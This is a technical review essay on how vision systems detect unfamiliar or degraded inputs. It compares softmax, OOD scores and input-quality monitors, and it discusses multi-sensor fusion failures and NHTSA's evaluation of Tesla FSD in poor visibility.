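A network's uncertainty can be high on familiar data and low on unfamiliar data. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several of the listed objects, so high uncertainty about the label is reasonable. The AUROC for telling these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Valdenegro-Toro also shows ordinary handwritten digits that leave a digit classifier highly uncertain. Conversely, networks were so confident about pictures of striped patterns that their uncertainty scores detected these pictures as unfamiliar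 no better than chance.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of new images, with the softmax threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, the threshold also accepted 66.5% of the new images. If 10 images in 1,000 were new, about 53 would be rejected, and only three of those would be new.

They went on to examine the usual remedies:

- **Scale.** On ImageNet-OOD, 77% of the new images passed with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14. Detection jumped for networks that had pretrained on the parent collection of ImageNet-OOD, but for those networks the "new" classes weren't new.
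- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, while the unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. In a small test with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **An extra "other" class.** A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice.

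The argument about ensembles and Bayesian methods holds only if more data eventually determine every weight. Izmailov and colleagues found that training leaves some weights undetermined, and those would stay uncertain even with more data.

Outlier training, usually called outlier exposure, adds unrelated images to the training set and penalizes the network for being confident about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x'), u\bigr)$$

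Here ℓ is the usual training loss, u gives every label equal probability, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the penalty raised the near AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.88 to 0.95. Li and colleagues also found gains on most sets of new objects, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers they used. But training the network to be unsure about strange-looking images also made it worse at classifying images it could otherwise have classified correctly. Its accuracy on shifted images of known objects, including corrupted ones, fell by more than ten points.

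The same argument applies to density models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centered on 2. The true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, approaches 0.92 because it ranks larger values as more unusual.

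These experiments show that the errors persist under every remedy tried. They provide less evidence about whether the errors matter. A network that has low confidence on a photograph of several objects has failed as an OOD detector, but its low confidence may be a reasonable sign that the label is wrong.

### Clean but strange, damaged but familiar

Whether a blurred photograph of a dog counts as out-of-distribution depends on who designs the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues include a "full-spectrum" version that treats it as in-distribution, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog. They add 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C to the in-distribution set, along with artistic renditions and new photographs of the known classes. They report that this setting is a significant challenge for all current methods.

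A perfect score on that benchmark would require a detector to rank every severely blurred photograph of a dog as more familiar than any sharp photograph of an unlisted object. That ranking is sensible for finding new classes, but it is the wrong behavior to reward if an engineer wants to know about a dirty lens.

Yang and colleagues used 13 networks to measure how far detectors are from this goal. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing images of new objects from three kinds of images of known objects.

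| Score | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores known objects as more unfamiliar than new ones. The nearest-neighbor score ranks a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new one about three-quarters of the time.

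One example is a photograph of an ostrich, which a ResNet-50 labeled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. Zooming in did not spoil the picture, and the network still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence. But the energy score, which had ranked the original as more familiar than over 99% of the new objects, ranked the zoomed version above only 84% of them. For two more elaborate detectors, the figure dropped to about 61%.

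Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on what a network has learned. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than another. The detectors still flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and passed noisy ones as familiar, but they performed at chance on new objects.

Evidence for the opposite mistake, in which a detector accepts a damaged image, is narrower. Density models make this mistake when damage lowers contrast, and detectors can also miss light damage, as they did in the tests by Becker and colleagues. But on ImageNet-C as a whole, the feature-based scores react more to corruption than to new objects. That is partly useful for someone who wants a warning about image damage, provided the scores flag the images that the network gets wrong.

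### Which score catches the errors?

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that researchers working on OOD detection usually say they aim to prevent a classifier's errors, but then measure whether a score can tell one dataset from another.

Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the error rate among the predictions a system keeps, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a network makes four predictions and the third most confident is wrong. Keeping the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the least confident prediction had been the wrong one instead, the average would be 0.063. A more accurate network also scores better, which is intended, because it has fewer errors to detect.

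The table shows results, multiplied by 1,000, for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100. The maximum logit is closely related to the energy score. Rows differ in how many errors are possible, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
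| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| With new objects from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| With house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The OOD scores do better than softmax only when new classes appear, and then only slightly. On corrupted images, Mahalanobis distance leaves about a fifth more silent failures than softmax does. Across six datasets, no published method beat the softmax scores over the whole range of shifts, although averaging softmax over dropout runs sometimes improved on plain softmax.

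Yang and colleagues found the same on ImageNet a year later. They mixed corrupted photographs of known objects with photographs of new objects and measured error-detection AUROC, counting every answer about a new object as wrong. Softmax reached 0.81, energy 0.76, Mahalanobis 0.57 and nearest neighbor 0.52. The last two methods' scores responded strongly to corruption but had little relation to which answers were wrong.

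A score can do better on OOD benchmarks while doing worse at detecting errors. On clean images, the maximum logit beat softmax by 0.7 points at detecting new objects but trailed it by 2.8 points at detecting errors. The maximum logit ranked misclassified ImageNet images higher than softmax did, which raises its score on an OOD benchmark because those images are in-distribution. It ranked the new objects no lower than softmax did.

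Earlier comparisons may have made softmax look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high confidences to exactly 1, which erases their order. For their Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened on 82% of images and cut the error-detection AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. Using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, largely avoids the loss.

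The networks in both studies are small by current standards. With the much larger ViT-G/14, Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit missed 45% of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD, while softmax missed 56%, so softmax no longer matches it at detecting new objects. Their comparison didn't cover errors on damaged images of known objects, where softmax had its clearest lead.

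## Can a monitor that judges the input alone do better?

An input monitor scores the image, or the features a network computes from it, without using the network's answer. It can be designed specifically to detect a dirty lens, whereas output confidence is meant to rank answers and most out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are meant to find new kinds of object.

Becker and colleagues write the reliability of a detector's output as a product:

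$$P_{\mathrm{deg}}(y \mid x, D) = P(y \mid x, D)\cdot P_{\mathrm{deg}}(x)$$

Here y is the output, x the image and D the training data. The first factor is the detector's usual confidence, and the second, the input term, describes whether the image is within an acceptable visual range. If a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 and the input term is 0.5, the product is 0.4. In thick fog the detector may output no boxes, so there is no confidence to multiply. In practice the researchers use the input term separately, as a gate that accepts or rejects the whole image.

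### Training a network to sort images by damage

Their monitor attaches to an ordinary object detector. With YOLOv10, it reads features from six layers of the part that processes the image, including the first and last. Later layers tend to lose the traces of damage, and a version that read only the last layer did worse. A small network condenses the features from each layer, joins the results and outputs an embedding z, a vector scaled to unit length.

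Training starts from clean photographs and damages them by random recipes. A recipe takes at most one operation from each of seven groups (blur, noise, compression, brightness, color, spatial distortion, and sharpness or contrast) and applies them in random order. Two different photographs damaged by the same recipe form a matching pair. A street and a bowl of fruit that have both been blurred and then compressed should get similar embeddings, while a noisy copy of the street should get a different one. For a matching pair A and B, the loss is

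$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_A, z_B)/t}}{\sum_{k \neq A} e^{\cos(z_A, z_k)/t}}$$

The sum runs over the other images in the training batch, and t is a constant. The loss falls when the matching pair moves closer together and the other images move farther away. This method, called contrastive training, needs no labels for the damage and does little to make the network encode what the picture shows.

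Some of the non-matching images are deliberately hard to tell apart. The researchers cut out the middle of a damaged image and enlarge it to full size, which keeps much of the content but loses resolution. Without these examples, the AUROC at the highest severity fell from 0.971 to 0.915.

Halfway through training, the method begins to keep a running average μ of the embeddings of clean images. This is the prototype. The warning score for a new image is its cosine distance from the prototype:

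$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

An image whose embedding points in the same direction as the prototype scores 0, and one at right angles to it scores 1. To set the alarm threshold, an engineer scores a set of clean images and picks the score that a chosen share of them, say 5%, exceed. This requires no damaged images or records of past failures, but a new camera may need a new threshold.

The monitor has its own branch because detection training rewards a network for ignoring damage, while the monitor has to respond to it. When Becker and colleagues trained a detector's backbone only to classify damage, detection accuracy fell substantially. Training it for both tasks recovered much of the loss, but not all. The separate branch leaves the detector unchanged and adds 0.67 milliseconds to a 4.87-millisecond pass, whereas a second ensemble member would double the computation.

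### The comparison on damaged photographs

Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on COCO photographs, assigning each image one type of corruption and applying it at five severities. The table gives the AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones.

| Warning score | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation monitor on YOLOv10 | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| Degradation monitor on three other detectors | 0.839 to 0.876 | 0.960 to 0.971 |
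| Detector features: activation histograms | 0.644 | 0.862 |
| Detector features: nearest neighbor | 0.659 | 0.789 |
| Detector features: Mahalanobis | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| ARNIQA quality model, distance to clean prototype | 0.736 | 0.857 |
| ARNIQA quality model, its own quality score | 0.521 | 0.602 |
| Detector confidence | 0.529 | 0.777 |
| Best normalizing flow | 0.497 | 0.736 |

The monitor outperforms confidence and the flow most on light damage, where those two perform close to chance. Detecting light damage is useful if the damage gets worse, but less useful if it stays too light to affect the detector.

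Detection varied widely between kinds of damage, which the mixed figures don't show. At severity one, the AUROC was above 0.99 for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, but only 0.55 for changed brightness and for spatter on the lens. Spatter became easy to detect only at severity four. In a second set of corruptions, the AUROC for darkening stayed at chance through four of the five strengths and then jumped to 0.98. The monitor could therefore miss a gradually darkening camera image for a long time.

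The score also doesn't reliably measure how bad the damage is. The monitor detected Gaussian noise almost perfectly at every level, but the average distance from the prototype tended to fall as the noise got stronger (a rank correlation of −0.90).

### Does the lead come from training on damage?

The monitor was trained on artificially damaged images, while the OOD scores and the flows learned what is normal from clean ones. The test corruptions aren't identical to the training ones, but both sets include noise, blur, JPEG compression and pixelation, so some of the monitor's lead may come from having trained on similar damage.

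Becker and colleagues ran controls that go a long way toward answering this. All of them read YOLOv10's features at several layers.

| Method | Trained on damage? | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average clean features | No | 0.636 | 0.804 |
| Classifier for clean or damaged | Yes | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| Classifier for the strength of damage | Yes | 0.849 | 0.895 |
| Degradation monitor | Yes | 0.886 | 0.971 |

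The clean-or-damaged classifier was trained on the same images and damage recipes as the monitor. It accounts for 87% of the monitor's improvement over the untrained distance at severity one, and 58% at severity five. So the objection is mostly right about light damage. Sorting images by type of damage adds something, especially when the damage is heavy, but an engineer who can simulate the expected damage would get much of the benefit from an ordinary classifier.

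The monitor transfers well to new scenes. Trained on COCO and tested without adjustment on KITTI, a set of road images, it reached 0.94 at severity one and 0.99 at severity five. On drone images, it reached 0.84 and 0.97. This is an advantage over OOD scores, which often react to new content. But the damage in these tests was again simulated.

The researchers used three driving datasets to test whether the monitor could separate images taken in real bad weather from images taken in normal conditions. They tested it as originally trained and again after adding simulated weather to the training recipes.

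| Real conditions | AUROC without simulated weather | AUROC with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 0.642 | 0.813 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 0.910 | 0.973 |
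| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 0.513 | 0.810 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light rain | 0.603 | 0.776 |

Simulated fog was almost perfectly detectable even at its lightest, with an AUROC of 0.99. Real dense fog was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.91 on another. Adding simulated weather to the training data improved detection in every case, though the gain ranged from three to thirty points.

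These figures probably overstate the monitor's performance a little. Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous images by hand, such as those labeled rainy in which only the road was wet. Images from clear and rainy days can also differ in scenery and lighting, which might make them easier to tell apart for reasons other than damage. The researchers tested only their own monitor on real weather, so they have shown its lead over the other methods only for simulated corruption.

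### Scores for image quality

No-reference quality scores are an older way to judge an image without looking at the system's answer. They are called "no-reference" because they need no undamaged copy of the image for comparison. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) describe the main types in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*. Some measure how far an image's pixel statistics depart from those of natural scenes. Others are neural networks that learn to predict the average rating people would give the image.

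People's ratings were a poor guide to the damage in the COCO test. The quality score from ARNIQA, a recent network, was barely better than guessing at severity one. Using the distance between ARNIQA's internal features and a clean prototype as the score instead reached 0.736, so the features contained information about the damage that was mostly lost in the final quality score. BRISQUE, a 2012 score based on pixel statistics, reached 0.747 at severity one and 0.825 at severity five. At severity one, it beat every method in the comparison table except the degradation monitor. BRISQUE takes little compute and needs no access to the detector, so it is a sensible baseline for any new monitor.

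Kees and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built a monitor from twelve simple properties of an image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness, saturation and the share of overexposed pixels. They trained a normalizing flow on these properties of road images. An image counts as good if its properties were common in the training data. Because the flow models contrast directly, unusually low contrast counts against an image, whereas a flow trained on raw pixels can rate a low-contrast image as highly likely.

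The flow responded to all six kinds of damage tested: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter. When features from a ResNet-18 replaced the twelve properties, the flow could not reliably detect any of the six. The test used only five images.

Their system then uses the score to change how the detector behaves. In poor images, it lowers the confidence a box needs before the detector reports it:

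$$\mathrm{threshold}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(L(x)-\tau)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

L(x) is the flow's log-likelihood for the image, and the researchers set τ to 33 and α to 0.15. An image with a log-likelihood of 33 gets a threshold of 0.5. At 23, the threshold drops to about 0.05, so the detector reports pedestrians even when its confidence is very low. At 43, the threshold would be 0.95, but the system caps it at 0.7.

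This helps a detector that would otherwise report nothing in fog. For a YOLO detector, the average share of pedestrians found per image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the share of reports that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. A second detector, DETR, gained about two points on the first measure and lost about two on the second. The baseline was a fixed threshold of 0.7, which is high. Lowering the threshold for every image would also find more pedestrians, so the result doesn't show how much the quality score contributed. Kees and colleagues point out that, taken to its limit, the method would always report a pedestrian when the image is completely unreadable, and the car would never move.

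Any monitor that learns what is normal from training data will accept faults that were already in those data. If the camera that recorded the training set had a slightly blurred lens, that blur will count as normal. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, reviewed 27 studies of data quality in systems such as vehicles and industrial sensors. They conclude that faults at the source can become part of the baseline and then be hard to detect during operation.

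### Damaged images and wrong answers

The main limit of an input monitor is that a model can be right on a damaged image and wrong on a clean one. A perfect damage detector would flag the overexposed pictures that a classifier still labeled correctly and accept most of the ordinary COCO photographs in which YOLOv8 missed people.

Input damage and model error are correlated on average. Becker and colleagues compared how well their monitor detected 24 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, with how much accuracy the detector lost. The rank correlation was 0.85, so damage that was easier to detect generally reduced accuracy more. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because the AUROC can't rise above 1 while accuracy keeps falling. Gopinath and colleagues describe an experiment in which noise was added to data and a quality score had a correlation of −0.95 with the model's prediction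 error. But results like these describe whole sets of data or one chosen kind of damage, so an operator can't use them to tell whether the detector has misread the current frame.

A monitor can instead learn from the perception system's mistakes. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a second network to predict from the camera's input whether the perception system would fail. They reasoned that an image can be recognizably difficult even when nobody knows the right answer.

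Their test case was a small drone with one forward camera, flying through a forest. The perception system estimated distances and used them to mark possible flight paths as clear or blocked. During training flights, a stereo camera provided a more trustworthy map, and each frame's label was the share of paths that the perception system had marked correctly. The failure predictor took the frame and the motion between frames as input and output a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.5, the drone left its planned path and moved for a few seconds without turning, since sudden rotation and bad exposure were known causes of failure.

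Such a predictor can catch a clean but confusing scene that a damage monitor would miss, and it can learn to ignore harmless damage. It also needs no knowledge of how the vision system works inside, as *IVOA* (2019) notes. But it does need examples of that system failing, and a new vision system will fail in different places.

Serious failures are also rare. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), robots fail catastrophically too seldom for a network to learn the link from images to such failures directly. The paper splits the problem in two:

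$$p(f \mid z) = \int p(f \mid \phi)\, p(\phi \mid z)\, d\phi$$

Here z is the image, φ describes the errors expected in the robot's perception, and f is a navigation failure. Errors in estimating distance are much easier to collect than crashes, so one model learns to predict these errors from the image and another learns how they lead to navigation failure.

A failure predictor is likely to miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training. It is also a neural network processing the same bad image, and it may be no less overconfident than the network it monitors. For example, the lead of Zimmermann and colleagues' method over OOD scores shrank to a few points in rain, snow and fog. Becker and colleagues avoided failure labels because no developer can collect examples of every way a system will fail.

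### Most alarms are false when most frames are fine

AUROC compares one bad image with one good one, as if the two were equally common. On a working camera, nearly all frames are good. Suppose that 1% of frames are degraded, and that a monitor catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 degraded ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be real. At 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise about three false alarms every two seconds.

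The degradation monitor doesn't quite reach that standard. With false alarms held at 5%, it missed 26% of images at severity one and 9% at severity five, while the detector's confidence missed 90% and 53%. To catch 95% of the lightly damaged images, the monitor would have had to reject 57% of the clean ones.

In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half the alarms to be real. Whether that matters depends on what the car does when an alarm goes off. False alarms can be fairly frequent if the car only relies more on its radar for a moment, but not if it stops.

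A dirty lens stays dirty for many frames, so a system can wait for repeated alarms. If frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% and still catch 86% of degraded sequences. But neighboring frames show almost the same scene. A tunnel entrance that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well, so the real benefit is smaller. Becker and colleagues judged each frame separately and left video for later work.

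### Testing a batch of frames

Statistical tests extend this idea by comparing a whole batch of recent images with a stored set of earlier ones. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of doing this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with batches of 10 to 10,000 images.

Images have too many pixels for the usual tests, so the first step is to reduce each one to a few numbers. The best method overall used the softmax probabilities of a classifier that had already trained on the original data. For each label, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the new probabilities with the old ones. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

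$$Z = \sup_{z}\,\bigl|F_p(z) - F_q(z)\bigr|$$

F_p(z) is the share of old images with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share for the new batch. With ten labels there are ten tests, so the procedure divides the usual 5% significance level by ten and raises an alarm if any test's p-value is below 0.5%. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at no more than 5% per batch.

Softmax outputs work here because they come from many images, whereas confidence on a single image is a weak warning. Suppose damage shifts a normally distributed score by a tenth of its standard deviation. For one image, the AUROC is 0.53, about what detector confidence achieved at severity one. Over 1,000 independent images, the average shifts by more than three times its standard error, which is easy to detect.

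Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't identify which images are bad. It also has to collect a batch of images first, so it is better suited to detecting a slowly failing sensor or a new hospital scanner than a sudden flash of glare. And it responds to any change in the mix of images. One of the shifts they tested removed some images of one class, which leaves every remaining image readable. A car driving from a city onto a motorway would produce a similar change.

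One proposed way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to train a classifier to tell the new images from the old. A person then labels the images the classifier is most confident are new, and checks how often the original network gets them right. This tests the network's answers and not just its inputs, but it requires someone to label images correctly.

### Combining the input signal with the answer

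Since input monitors and confidence detect different things, combining them seems natural. *PaTAS* tests one way to do it. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, score how well each pixel conforms to the training data, giving most weight to pixels that hardly varied there. They combine this with a measure of trust in the network's weights to get a factor P between 0 and 1. If the network has K labels and a confidence of p̂, the final score is

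$$P\,\hat p + \frac{1-P}{K}$$

The score is the ordinary confidence when trust is full and the chance of guessing right when trust is zero. The table lists AUROCs for fully connected networks on the digits and clothing pictures and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Input score alone | Softmax alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted digits | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.972 |
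| Detect corrupted clothing pictures | 0.994 | 0.558 | 0.835 |
| Detect corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| Detect errors on corrupted digits | – | 0.974 | 0.895 |
| Detect errors on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images | – | 0.807 | 0.798 |

On digits, the combined score detected corruption less well than the input score and errors less well than softmax. Suppose the network reads a corrupted digit correctly with 99% confidence, and P is 0.5. The combined score is 0.545. A clean but ambiguous digit with 60% confidence and a P of 1 keeps its score of 0.60, so it ranks as safer. Corruption barely reduced the network's accuracy on digits, so lowering the scores of all corrupted images mostly penalized correct answers. On CIFAR-10, where corruption did cause errors, the combined score was the best at detecting corruption by a small margin and almost matched softmax at detecting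 errors.

The input score also depends heavily on the kind of picture. Digits are centered on a black background, so stray light in a corner is clearly abnormal. Street photographs of traffic signs have no such fixed pixels, and the combined score detected corruption in them with an AUROC of only 0.545. Ouattara and colleagues can predict this problem from the training images before deployment, but most vehicle cameras would presumably have the same problem.

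A quality score can also change how the system interprets the answer. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) applies this to software that uses several online copies of an image to judge whether it is real or AI-generated. The method fits one bell curve to the detector's scores for real images and another to its scores for fake ones, and both curves vary with image quality. The curves overlap more for poor copies, so the same score is weaker evidence. The method moves that score toward zero, which makes the copy count for less in the total.

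The same idea could help with calibration. No single temperature suits both clear and foggy images, but a system with a quality score could choose a different temperature for each. It would have to learn the right temperatures from labeled images of both kinds, and those temperatures would be reliable only for damage like that in the labeled images.

For catching errors, the most careful recent test of a combined score is by Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Their method, CANARY, measures how typical an image's features are of the class the network has chosen, so it isn't a pure input monitor. It first removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and softmax already uses them. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the chosen class. It converts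 this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and adds their logarithms with a weight w:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight was chosen using only clean images and ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so softmax always got most of the weight. The table gives the average error-detection AUROC over 77 shifted test sets, most of them from ImageNet-C.

| Network | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | CANARY |
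|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.525 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.776 | 0.684 | 0.841 |

The gains are less than one point, but they are dependable. Across five networks and 385 comparisons, CANARY's AUROC was at least as good as softmax's in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. CANARY helped most where softmax was weakest, and more on unusual real photographs than on synthetic corruption. Shin and Kim also identify a case CANARY can't catch. If damage or an odd viewpoint makes an image look like a typical member of the wrong class, the network's confidence and the features both appear normal.

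## What happens when sensors degrade in real vehicles and clinics?

Most of the tests so far used software to damage images after they were captured. In a working vehicle, the damage occurs at the sensor or in front of it. It may affect only part of the view, and it can last a fraction of a second or months. Many vehicles also carry several kinds of sensor, which fail under different conditions.

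### How cameras, lidar and radar fail

Bajpayee, of the chipmaker NVIDIA, divides camera blindness into two types. In occlusion, something opaque such as mud, dust or snow covers part of the view, or the sun saturates the pixels, and perception there is usually lost completely. In reduced visibility, caused by heavy rain, water droplets, glare or fog, the image still contains some usable information, but the perception results deserve less confidence. NVIDIA's ClearSightNet network marks both types of region on the image and calculates what fraction of the picture they cover. Bajpayee gives its processing time per frame, about 0.7 milliseconds on a separate graphics processor and 1.3 on an integrated one, but no error rates.

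Marking damaged regions is useful because their position matters. A splash of mud that covers 3% of the frame is harmless against the sky but can hide a pedestrian at the roadside, and a single quality score for the whole image would be nearly the same in both cases. Kees and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their monitor and say that local quality may matter more for finding pedestrians. Most of the standard synthetic corruptions cover the whole picture, so they don't test for this limitation.

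Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It provides its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. But fog droplets and dust also reflect the pulses, which creates false points close to the car and weakens the returns from distant objects. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much more easily. Its picture is coarse, though, and reflections from metal surfaces can make it detect objects that aren't there.

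Some faults don't degrade any individual reading. If a camera drops frames and the software keeps using one that is 0.2 seconds old, a car traveling at 30 meters per second has moved six meters since that frame was taken. If a knock turns the camera by one degree relative to the lidar, the positions the two sensors give for an object 50 meters away differ by about 0.9 meters. The images are still sharp and well lit, so a monitor that checks them one at a time can't detect either fault. Detecting them requires timestamps or a comparison with another sensor.

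### One bad sensor can spoil a good one

Carrying several sensors should help a vehicle, since weather rarely degrades them all equally. In *Robustness Against Unknown Noise for Raw Data Fusing Neural Networks*, Bijelic, Muench and colleagues describe pedestrians in a fog chamber who were barely visible to a standard camera but clearly visible to a gated one. A gated camera times its exposure to exclude light scattered back by nearby fog. Whether a vehicle benefits depends on how it combines the sensors' readings.

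With late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a set of rules combines their reports. With feature-level fusion, a single network joins the features from all the sensors partway through and processes them together. This can extract more from clean data, but nothing in the network's structure stops noise in one channel from affecting the result. Suppose the network computes the probability of a car as

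$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b-2)}}$$

where a is the evidence from the camera and b the evidence from the lidar. If a clearly visible car gives 3 for each, the probability is 98%. With no evidence from the camera (a = 0), it is still 73%. But if noise makes the camera's features resemble empty road and a becomes −3, the probability falls to 12%, although the lidar reading hasn't changed. The faulty camera is worse than no camera at all.

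Bijelic and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2018. They cut about 14,000 pictures of cars and 340,000 of background from the KITTI road images, and used half for training and half for validation. Their network was two copies of a small image classifier, joined near the end. Each copy received a different picture of the same class, to imitate two sensors viewing one object. In a second experiment, with pedestrians, one copy received a grayscale image and the other a depth image computed from stereo cameras.

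The researchers then added strong noise or blur to only one channel. They kept the detection threshold at the value that gave 95% precision on clean data, since a deployed system wouldn't detect the fault. The table gives the median share of objects found across 63 trained networks for cars and 45 for pedestrians.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, both channels clean | 97.1% | 97.3% |
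| Cars, one channel blurred | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| Cars, one channel noisy | 42.7% | 86.2% |
| Pedestrians, both channels clean | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Pedestrians, one channel blurred | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Pedestrians, one channel noisy | 46.1% | 92.2% |

With ordinary training, the network missed more than half of the objects when one channel was noisy, even though the other channel showed them clearly. Pictures of background vary enormously, while pictures of cars are fairly alike, so the network learns a tight boundary around "car" and treats nearly everything outside it as background. Noise moves a car's features across that boundary, and the network then misses the car.

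The network's confidence did not reveal this. When the researchers disturbed pictures of background, the network became more confident that they were background. Precision also rose, because the network reported fewer objects and a larger share of those reports were correct. As with the drone detector in fog, checking only the reported objects would have missed the problem.

The remedy was to train on mixed pairs, with an object in one channel and background in the other, labeled as objects. The network learned to detect a car if either channel showed one, and this carried over to kinds of noise and blur that were not in the training data. Training on one specific kind of noise doesn't seem to carry over to others. Mixed training made no difference when both channels were noisy, as one would expect with no clean channel to use.

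These were small classifiers working on cropped pictures, and the car experiment used two camera images instead of two kinds of sensor. The figures demonstrate the mechanism but give little indication of how often it affects current vehicles.

Accepting a report from either sensor also increases false reports. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians and each report a nonexistent one in 1% of frames. If their errors are independent, accepting either report reduces the misses to 1% but doubles the false reports to about 2%. Requiring both to agree reduces false reports to 0.01% but raises the misses to 19%. Dense fog impairs camera and lidar together, so their errors won't be independent, and accepting either report will reduce misses by less than in this example.

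Kees and colleagues point out that a second sensor can verify a detection, whereas a missed object goes unnoticed. That is true when the second sensor is used only to confirm the first one's detections. If each sensor has a separate detector running all the time, the lidar can detect a pedestrian that the camera missed, provided the fault affects only one of them. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is wrong, but a third sensor can settle that, as can a quality score that identifies the camera as the impaired one.

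### Tesla's degradation detection

A car that relies on cameras alone can't cross-check them against another kind of sensor, so it depends more on recognizing bad images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision, is such a system. In mid-2021, when Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras only, it added what it calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver.

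The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and the suspected defect was that the system's controls failed to react properly to reduced visibility.

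By the time NHTSA closed the evaluation on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and had changed its description of the suspected defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the defect as the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

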